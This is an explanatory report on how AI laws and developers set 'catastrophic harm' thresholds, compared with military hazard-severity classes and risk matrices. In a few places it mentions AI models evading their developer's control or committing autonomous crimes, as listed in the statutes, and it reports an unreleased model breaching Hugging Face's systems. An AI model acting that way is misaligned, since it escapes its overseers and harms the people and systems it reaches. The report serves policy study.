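# How safety-critical industries and catastrophe insurers classify severity, and what carries over to AI harm thresholds

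## What a severity line is, and where AI laws and developers have drawn theirs

A severity line separates harms that a rule treats as grave enough for special measures from those it leaves to ordinary measures. Several fields drew such lines long before anyone wanted them for artificial intelligence. The US military sorts equipment hazards by the worst outcome each could produce. Aircraft regulators set a maximum probability for each class of failure, and British and Dutch regulators limit how often accidents with a given death toll may happen. Catastrophe insurers pay when losses pass an agreed total, or when an official declares that an event qualifies.

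Laws and company policies on advanced AI now need a similar line between serious and catastrophic harm, because most of them attach their new duties to "catastrophic" or "severe" harm from the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois all set the line at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set its own line in 2025 at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. There is very little on the public record about why these numbers were chosen.

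### Hazard, severity, likelihood and risk

The water in a garden swimming pool is a hazard, meaning something that can do harm, whether or not it ever does. Severity is how bad the outcome is if harm occurs, which could be a swallowed mouthful of water, a near-drowning that causes brain damage, or a death. Likelihood is how probable each outcome is over a given period, and it can change while severity stays the same. If the owner leaves the gate open and a family with a toddler moves in next door, a drowning becomes much more probable but no worse. Risk combines likelihood and severity, so a pool behind a locked fence and a pool beside a nursery school have the same worst outcome but very different risks.

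People who deal with many outcomes usually group them into severity classes, which are named bands such as "minor" or "catastrophic", each with a written definition. A threshold is a value at which a rule starts to apply. For example, a town might require a fence around any pool deeper than 60 centimetres. Depth is easy to measure and tends to correlate with danger, but it is not itself a measure of severity or likelihood. AI rules also use proxies. Developers often set a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which they must add safeguards or stop, rather than a risk threshold, which would require an estimate of how probable the harm is.

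A severity line can determine how much safety work someone must do beforehand, whether an activity may go ahead, and what happens after an event. In the pool example, the owner of a deep pool must build a fence because a child could drown, but the owner of a paddling pool need not. An inspector may refuse to open a public pool with a drain strong enough to trap a swimmer, but allow one with chipped tiles to open. After an accident, a death leads to an investigation and perhaps an insurance payment, while a grazed knee is treated with a plaster.

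The same figure does not suit all three purposes equally well. After an accident, investigators can count the injured and add up the invoices, so "more than 50 people" is a workable test, if sometimes a slow one. Before an accident, someone has to imagine what could go wrong and judge which of those events would exceed that number. If the line only determines how much paperwork and testing a company must do, a rough judgment may be good enough, because an error wastes some effort or leaves a gap that others can still fill. If the line can keep a product off the market, the company has a strong reason to dispute that judgment. AI legislators started with a line of this last kind and, as the drafting history shows, largely abandoned it.

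### The definition in California's statute

California's Senate Bill 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those two numbers settle who has duties. They have no bearing on how bad a harm must be, which is the business of a separate term, "catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk has four elements:

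1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm passes at least one of two marks: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

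Only the third element is strictly a severity line. The first concerns likelihood, which the legislature did not quantify. The Act also does not define "serious injury". Deaths and serious injuries appear to be counted together, so an incident with one death and 50 serious injuries would fall on the same side of the line as one with 51 deaths. Summaries that mention only "50 deaths" therefore understate the law's reach.

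Summaries disagree about the fourth element. The statute requires the harm to be one "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and then lists weapons assistance, autonomous crime and evasion of the developer's control. Any one of these three is enough, but only together with the casualties or damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill this way in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025. Contrary to the statute's wording, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the casualty and damage figures and the three kinds of conduct as four separate items, any of which would be enough. On that reading, a model that could evade its developer's control would pose a catastrophic risk even if nobody stood to be hurt.

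This distinction affects which incidents could count as catastrophic risks. In August 2026, OpenAI was changing its safety practices after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the kinds of conduct were alternatives to the harm figures, a breach like that could count as a catastrophic risk however small the damage. Under the actual text, somebody would also have to show a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property losses.

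The conduct requirement also excludes some harm that is well above the Act's numerical thresholds. Suppose a hospital chain builds its dosing software on a frontier model. One night the software recommends the wrong dose in every ward, and nurses who trust it give the drug to 80 patients, who die. Most people would call this a catastrophe, but the risk of it would fall outside the Act because the model did not assist with a weapon, commit a crime on its own or evade anyone's control.

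Most summaries don't mention a second ambiguity. Read strictly, "arising from a single incident" could apply only to the property damage, so that deaths could be added up across many incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read it as applying to both kinds of harm, which is the more natural reading. But the Act does not define "incident", so it is unclear whether a model that steals $3 billion from thousands of bank accounts over a year has caused one incident or thousands.

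The definition excludes some risks whatever their size. One exclusion covers information that a model outputs if people can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Another covers lawful activity of the federal government. A third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The Act otherwise counts intangible property as property, but a separate section provides that loss of value of equity is not damage to or loss of property. If a model's failure wiped $50 billion off the stock market, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold.

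California's severity line mainly determines what safety work a developer must do before any harm occurs. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets its own thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk. The Act sets no level of catastrophic risk above which a model can't be released, but a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The line also affects what developers must report afterward, since reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Some other incidents, such as loss of control of a model, must be reported if they cause even a single bodily injury.

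### How the numbers moved

The California line has a predecessor in Senate Bill 1047, also sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version from 2024, which used the concept of a "hazardous capability". A model had one if it could enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without it. The harms were "mass casualties" from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

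By the time the bill reached the governor, the term had become "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime and added mass casualties as an alternative. It did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". For weapons of mass destruction, only mass casualties counted, so a chemical release that closed a port for a year but hurt few people would not have met that part of the definition. It might still have qualified under a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". The dollar amounts were to rise with inflation every year from 2026.

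This bill differs from its successor mainly in the job its severity line does. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The line would therefore have done the second of the three jobs, deciding whether an activity may go ahead, and it depended on a casualty figure that nobody had written down.

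Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the long extract of his veto message that the Assembly committee later reprinted, he objected to which models the bill covered. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous or more so. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He did not object in the extract to the bill's thresholds of $500 million in damage or mass casualties.

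Wiener's next attempt did specify a number of people. The July 2025 draft defined a catastrophic risk as one involving death of or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm could arise from a single incident or from a "scheme, or course of conduct", and it had to involve one of four dangerous capabilities. The only reason for these figures found so far in the legislative papers is in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16. The committee's staff wrote that the high threshold creates a regime "in which only the most dire situations are captured". This is a reasonable argument for a high threshold, but it would support 40 or 1,000 people as well as it supports 100.

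The legislature has a much stronger justification for the conduct it listed (weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control) than for the casualty threshold it chose. A working group of academics that Newsom convened after the veto had advised legislators to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI models add to the existing risk from older technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that each listed capability used to require expert-level knowledge. A search engine may lead somebody to a paper on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can synthesize the material and guide the reader through making one. The same reasoning presumably explains why the final Act excludes information that is already publicly accessible.

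Between July and September, the number of people in the definition fell from 100 to 50, which widened the bill's reach. Nearly every other change in that round of amendments narrowed or weakened the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made to meet opponents' concerns: the independent audits were removed, the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and several exemptions were added, including one for equity. Within the definition, "scheme, or course of conduct" was deleted, merely assisting in a cyberattack no longer counted, and "limited human intervention" was tightened to "no meaningful human oversight". The committee's list omits the change from 100 to 50, and its discussion of the bill's scope gives the new figure without comment. The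 change may have been a concession to the bill's supporters, though that is a guess.

In its advice on which developers to cover, the working group had also urged legislators to keep a way to update their thresholds or even replace the metrics altogether. California followed this advice in part. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", and California did not bring back the inflation adjustment from 2024. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will therefore stay the same until legislators change them, and inflation will reduce the real value of the $1 billion.

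### New York and Illinois

New York reached the same line by a different route. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had finished. The text as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" similarly to SB 1047, as death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

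In that version, harm done by another person would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or lessened the harm. Like SB 1047, the New York bill used its severity line to block some deployments. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

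Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, then reached a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, she approved the original on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass amendments bringing it closer to California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repealed the June text and substituted California's definition nearly word for word, with the same 50-person threshold, kinds of conduct, exclusions and rule on equity. It dropped the ban on deployment at unreasonable risk and the rule on intervening human actors.

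New York chose 50 because California had. Using the same number helps companies that would otherwise have to assess the same model against two lines, but it has no connection with how much harm society can absorb. It also means that any reasoning behind the number was done only once, in Sacramento in the late summer of 2025. Unlike California, New York has a process for revisiting its harm figures. Starting in 2028, the office that runs the law must report each year on any updates it recommends to the article, including those figures.

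Illinois followed with its Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Its definition is "virtually identical" to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also treats the three as consistent. If the wording does match that closely, the listed conduct is an extra condition in Illinois too, although Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* presents it as an alternative. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly gives New York's figure as 100 people, which comes from the June 2025 text before it was amended. Capitol News Illinois reported the property figure as $1 million instead of $1 billion. The same article cites lawmakers' estimate that the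 three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, which the lawmakers consider enough to create a de facto national standard.

California's Act has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Text | People dead or seriously injured | Money | Events that count together | Main job of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million in damage | One cyberattack or a series; otherwise open | Bars release at unreasonable risk |
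| RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion, including rights in money | Open | Bars deployment at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, draft (July 2025) | More than 100 | More than $1 billion, including rights in money | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Safety work and disclosure |
| SB 53, enacted (September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident | Safety work and disclosure |
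| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident | Safety work and disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident | Safety work, disclosure and audits |

The only two texts that used the severity line to hold back a model never took effect in that form. The sample is too small to show that legislators could agree on a number once little depended on it, and both governors had other objections.

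### The developers' own lines

AI companies were already defining severity before any of these laws took effect, in the documents where they promise to test their models for dangerous abilities. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI uses this definition to help choose which kinds of danger to track, including biological and chemical capabilities. Decisions about a particular model then depend on capability thresholds.

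This threshold is far higher than the states'. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, then OpenAI's severe harm begins at roughly 40 times California's casualty figure and 200 times its damage figure. The gap in damage is somewhat smaller than that ratio suggests, because economic damage can include lost output and other losses besides property damage. Still, many harms would fall between the two thresholds, such as a cyberattack that killed 500 people, which would be catastrophic under California's law but too small to count as severe under OpenAI's framework.

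Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started from almost the same figures. In September 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. It also required that the model directly cause the devastation and that the devastation would not have occurred without it. California's "materially contribute" test is much easier to satisfy.

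Two other large developers first described severity in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, refers to severe harm and sets out "critical capability levels", which describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous without safeguards. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 described catastrophic outcomes as large in scale, devastating and possibly irreversible, and named particular ones in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. An evaluator can test whether a model makes a named outcome achievable, which is hard to do with only a number of deaths, but an outsider cannot tell whether Meta's threshold for catastrophe is higher or lower than California's. All of these companies revise their frameworks often, so these descriptions apply to the versions dated here and may not match the latest ones.

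OpenAI's case shows that such a line can quickly become uncertain. On May 28, 2026, the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It defines "systemic risk" using California's formula, as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from the development, storage, use or deployment of OpenAI's most advanced models. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the 2025 Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so that framework was still in effect at that point.

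Less than three months later, on August 18, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, Axios reported. It kept using the old thresholds in the meantime. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was its first to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. Its November 18 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is organised by stages in a model's life, from research through internal use to release. The figures of thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars are therefore best read as OpenAI's last known severity line, which it may not keep.

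OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It says the documentation should ideally match the safety cases used in other safety-critical industries, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It concedes that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and unexpected complexity emerges at each level of capability.

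## The view that hazards should be sorted by their worst outcome: the US military standard

The argument for sorting hazards into severity classes by their worst outcome is that engineers can do it early, while they can still design the worst hazards out. They usually know how a new vehicle or weapon could hurt someone long before they know how often it will. A drawing of a powered arm shows that the arm could crush somebody, but a reliable failure rate takes years of service to establish, and by then the design is expensive to change.

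The US military has sorted hazards by their worst outcome since 1969, under a standard called MIL-STD-882. The edition in force is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), known as 882E, with a short amendment from 2023. It covers hardware and software from first design to disposal, and contractors must follow it when their contract requires it. A hazard that could cause even one death falls in its top severity class, "catastrophic".

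### The four severity classes

Under the US military standard, engineers consider the harm to people, environmental damage and financial loss each hazard could cause. Each severity class lists several outcomes, and any one of them is enough to put a hazard in that class, so a hazard is classified by its worst outcome.

| Class | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
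| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

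The Department of Defense calculates the monetary loss in its severity table by adding up the costs of repairs, environmental cleanup, injuries and illness, along with environmental liabilities and any known fines. California's $1 billion threshold for AI harm, by contrast, counts only property damage or loss.

California's threshold is 100 times higher than 882E's threshold for a catastrophic outcome in money and about 50 times higher in lives, but an outcome could pass California's threshold without being catastrophic under 882E. Suppose a gas leak sends 60 workers to hospital and all of them recover. Under 882E that outcome is only critical, but the same harm could exceed California's threshold, depending on what a court takes "serious injury" to mean. The military classes depend heavily on whether an injury is permanent and very little on how many people are injured. In the top class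 the number doesn't matter at all, since a fault that could kill one mechanic and a fault that could kill a thousand people are both catastrophic.

Such a low threshold makes sense for its purpose. A system with a hazard in the top class can still go into service, but the hazard gets closer attention, and someone more senior may have to take responsibility for it. A weapons programme needs a threshold that covers every hazard that could kill a crew member, whereas California's was meant for much larger disasters.

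### Adding probability

Engineers also assign each hazard a probability level, because severity alone would rate a loose handrail over a deep shaft the same as a faulty ejection seat. A table called a risk matrix combines severity and probability into one of four risk levels. The probability descriptions below are for a whole fleet, and the numbers come from an optional appendix.

| Probability level | Across a fleet | Example number | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
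|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | Continuously experienced | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable | Will occur frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional | Will occur several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
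| E. Improbable | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F. Eliminated | Cannot occur | None | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A severity class and a probability level combine into a code, such as 1C for an occasional catastrophic hazard. The Department of Defense prefers to use real failure data, but considers the verbal descriptions of probability "necessary and appropriate" when no such data exist. A programme needs formal approval to use its own version of the tables.

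A hazard probability is also meaningless without a specific exposure period, as the Department of the Air Force (2026) warns in a supplement for its Arnold test complex. One failure in 1,000 flight hours, for example, is far more frequent than one in 1,000 aircraft lifetimes.

The risk level determines who must accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, the programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks must be accepted at the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks by the top acquisition official of the military service or of the whole department. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally agree before a serious or high risk is accepted. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, still had the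 instruction on its official list in August 2026.

The matrix rates a catastrophic hazard as at least a medium risk unless engineers remove it, and training, warning signs and protective clothing don't count as removal. The matrix has no "forbidden" category, so work can continue despite a high risk if someone very senior signs off.

### One hazard from first score to acceptance

Suppose the Army is buying 500 trucks with a powered arm that loads artillery shells. The arm could start moving and kill a soldier who is reaching in to clear a jam, so the hazard is catastrophic. Similar arms on an older fleet of 500 trucks killed three soldiers over the trucks' working lives. That is 0.006 deaths per truck, and it means the hazard occurred "several times" across the fleet, so it is classed as occasional. Its first score is 1C, a high risk.

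The engineers must now try remedies in a fixed order, starting with the most effective. A rack that soldiers load by hand would eliminate the hazard, but the shells are too heavy. Changing the design to use a weaker motor fails for the same reason. The engineers then try engineered safety features and find one that works, a switch that cuts the power whenever the guard door is open. In tests the switch fails once in 50 tries. The expected number of deaths per truck falls to 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,000, which counts as "remote". The arm can still kill, so the severity doesn't change and the score becomes 1D, a serious risk. To reach "improbable", the engineers would need a further 120-fold reduction.

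They add the remaining remedies too, a buzzer and then signs and training, but these count for little. The Department of Defense tells programmes to avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective gear alone for any catastrophic or critical hazard. In its Arnold supplement, the Department of the Air Force puts the rate of human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so a major safeguard that depends on a person can't bring the probability below level C. By that rule, a truck protected by training alone would stay at 1C. The error rate may also matter to anyone who proposes human oversight as the main safeguard on an AI system.

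The programme executive officer now decides whether to accept the 1D risk, after the soldiers' representative concurs. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on risk acceptance, Gill (2012) treats that concurrence as a recommendation. The officer can still refuse a risk that the users would accept.

Officials must also accept risks that arise before the design is finished. If soldiers try out a prototype before the switch is ready, they face the 1C risk, and the service's top acquisition official must accept it before the trial starts. Older editions of the standard had a single "residual mishap risk", which somebody accepted once, after all the safety work was done. According to *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), the department changed its policy in March 2007 to require acceptance before any exposure to a known hazard. Rodriguez adds that the old concept encouraged programmes to "close" hazards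 and stop looking for improvements. Since 2012 the standard has distinguished the initial risk, the target risk that the programme hopes to reach, and the risk at each event, such as a test. The Arnold supplement still uses "residual risk" for whatever remains after the safeguards.

An acceptance also covers only the configuration that the official saw. If the door switches corrode after two winters and the risk rises back to 1C, someone senior has to accept it again before soldiers can keep using the trucks. The alternative is to ground the fleet, but Gill notes that commanders generally find this unacceptable because they have missions to carry out. She advises them to set a deadline for the repair and provide warnings and training in the meantime, so in practice a high score often leads to a commitment to fix the problem by a set date.

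### Software, where probability drops out

The truck example depended on counting past failures. The Department of Defense abandons that method for software because it considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. It says historical data can't provide that probability, since most software is written for one application. Engineers can count failures among thousands of nearly identical valves, but a new guidance program has no such counterparts.

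Engineers assign software a criticality index from 1 to 5 by combining the severity of what could go wrong with how much control the software has. A lower number means more safety work.

| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
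| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
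| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and gives no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 it may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing. If software moves the loading arm and nothing can stop the arm in time, the software is at index 1. If a soldier has to press a button to complete every movement, and independent mechanisms catch faults, the software is at index 2.

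If a programme leaves the work unfinished, the risk assessment counts that as a high risk at index 1, a serious risk at index 2, and so on down. The manager must then either pay for the analysis or ask a senior official to accept the risk formally. Not knowing enough about the software therefore raises the assessed risk, which is a sensible default when nobody can estimate a failure rate.

Some AI systems would fit this table well. An AI agent that ran a power station's controls faster than anyone could intervene would be in category 1, and its developer would have to run the fullest set of checks even if nobody had estimated how often it would fail. A chatbot that explained how to grow a pathogen would fit badly, because it controls no hardware and so would reach category 4 at most. The standard also defines a mishap as unintentional harm, which leaves out a user who means to kill people.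 Of the conduct listed in California's definition of catastrophic risk, autonomous crime and evasion of control have rough counterparts in the software table, but help with weapons has none.

The required work is harder to transfer than the categories. A reviewer can learn what a conventional program will do by reading its code, but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, and reading them reveals little. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about hardware methods. An assessor can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but can't divide a modern neural system into parts that way. A developer could keep the principle that unfinished analysis counts as high risk, but would need a substitute for code review.

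### How the standard changed

The US military standard, MIL-STD-882, originally classified hazards by severity alone. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) reports that the 1969 original required a safety programme for everything the Department of Defense bought, and that engineers did not have to add probability until the first revision, in June 1977. Presumably severity alone had flagged too many hazards, since almost all military equipment can kill someone. The 1977 revision also made formal risk acceptance central to the process. The standard first covered software in detail in 1984. The 2000 edition, 882D, replaced the detailed task descriptions with statements of what the department wanted, and the 2012 edition restored them at the request of government and industry.

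The 2012 edition also raised the dollar values. The threshold for a catastrophic loss rose from $1 million in 882D to $10 million, so losing a $3 million radar moved from the top class to the second. Inflation explains very little of this increase, since US consumer prices rose by only about a third between the two editions. According to Smith's account of the draft, the values were raised to match the costs of current programmes and to make the scale logarithmic, so that each is ten times the one below. The human criterion stayed at one death, so the balance between money and lives shifted. Inflation will also shift that balance in California's law.

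The same edition made the mandatory definitions of probability purely verbal and moved the numbers to the appendix (Gill, 2012, *MIL-STD-882E*, a companion talk on the safety process).

The 2023 amendment, Change 1, widened the range of people whose safety the process considers. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces it to a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to abort a missile after launch or adjust the size of an explosion. Change 1 defined civilian harm to cover deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects from military operations, and listed civilian harm requirements as an example of what a programme must identify. Her list of the changes does not mention the severity classes or the matrix.

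Work on replacing MIL-STD-882E has been slow. Federal policy favors standards written outside government, so a working group set up in 2021 identified 31 candidates. Hales reports that only one merited full evaluation and that the group rejected it in December 2022. Its faults included having no compulsory risk matrix and no requirement to obtain approval before exposing people to a known hazard. By October 2024 the group had found 62 gaps in 882E itself, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). If the department approved a revision, the Air Force would write a new edition, 882F, in increments and then plan an 882G. The working group's structure includes the Pentagon's chief AI office, but that doesn't show how a new edition would treat AI. The catalogue entry in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1 as the current version, and the Air Force was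 still working from it in May 2026.

### Cox's objection to risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published the best-known criticism in a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He showed mathematically that coarse bands can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. By his estimate, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common, as is true of many real hazards. In that case, Cox argued, a matrix can do worse than random choice.

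Under the military's own thresholds, a smaller risk can rank above a larger one. Suppose a fault would destroy $10 million of equipment and has a probability of 2 in a million. It is catastrophic and remote, so its risk is serious. Another fault would cost $900,000 and has a probability of 9 in 1,000. It is marginal and occasional, so its risk is only medium. Multiplying loss by probability gives an expected loss of $20 for the first fault and $8,100 for the second, which is about 400 times larger. Yet the first fault goes to the more senior official.

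Cox also objected that two people can rate the same risk differently, and the loading arm is an example. For a single item, rather than a fleet, the standard describes "occasional" as likely to happen sometime in the item's life, and "remote" as unlikely but possible. At 0.006 deaths per truck, a death in any particular truck is unlikely. An engineer who used the single-item wording would score the arm 1D before anyone had fitted a switch, so the initial risk would be serious instead of high. The Department of Defense requires each programme to write down any numerical definitions it uses, which makes the choice visible, but two programmes can still choose differently.

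Defenders of the matrix can fairly reply to part of this criticism that expected loss isn't the only reasonable measure of risk, and that people may want extra protection against the worst outcomes. The Department of the Air Force makes this argument in the Arnold supplement, acknowledging that its matrix is not scaled logarithmically on both axes and describing the result as "hazard aversion". The matrix is also meant for a modest purpose, which is deciding who reviews a hazard when nobody has good numbers. A programme that has the numbers Cox's comparisons require can use them.

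Aversion to large losses can't explain the whole error. The $10 million loss is about 11 times as large as the $900,000 one, but 4,500 times less likely, and few people are that averse to a large equipment loss. Most of the error comes from the width of the "remote" band, whose highest probability is 1,000 times its lowest.

That part can be repaired by having both scales rise in factors of ten, with no open-ended band at the top, and ranking each risk by the sum of its two band numbers. Each band then spans a factor of ten, so the expected losses within one rank span at most a factor of 100. The next rank up starts ten times higher, so the two ranks overlap by a factor of ten. A smaller risk can still outrank a larger one, but only if the larger is less than ten times its size. That error is tolerable for a first sorting of hazards, but probably not for deciding how to divide a safety budget.

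### Severity bands in AI risk assessment

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have built an AI assessment method that uses bands of this type. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace chains of events leading to an accident and estimate how likely each chain is. Because AI has little accident history, they replace point estimates of likelihood and severity with coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude.

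An assessor using the method first looks for hazards by examining aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and access. The assessor then traces how each aspect could lead to harm in society, working both forwards and backwards through the steps, and assigns likelihood and severity bands, recording the evidence and assumptions for each. A workbook combines the results into a report card. For a risk of unauthorised access to private data, analysis might identify possible routes of attack and testing might show which ones work.

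The bands let assessors compare a cyberattack with a chemical release on one scale, but they don't make the underlying judgments more accurate. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Under the military rule that an acceptance covers only one configuration, each new release or round of fine-tuning could require a fresh assessment. That would be a heavy burden for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

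*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, describes how refineries sort hazards on a matrix much like the military one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that opposes building superintelligent AI for now, published the essay, but the views are the author's own. The highest risk refineries routinely accept from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. Well-run companies treat any risk in the matrix's top zone as unacceptable and may shut down a plant to avoid it, though the engineer admits that they try every alternative first, including motivated reasoning.

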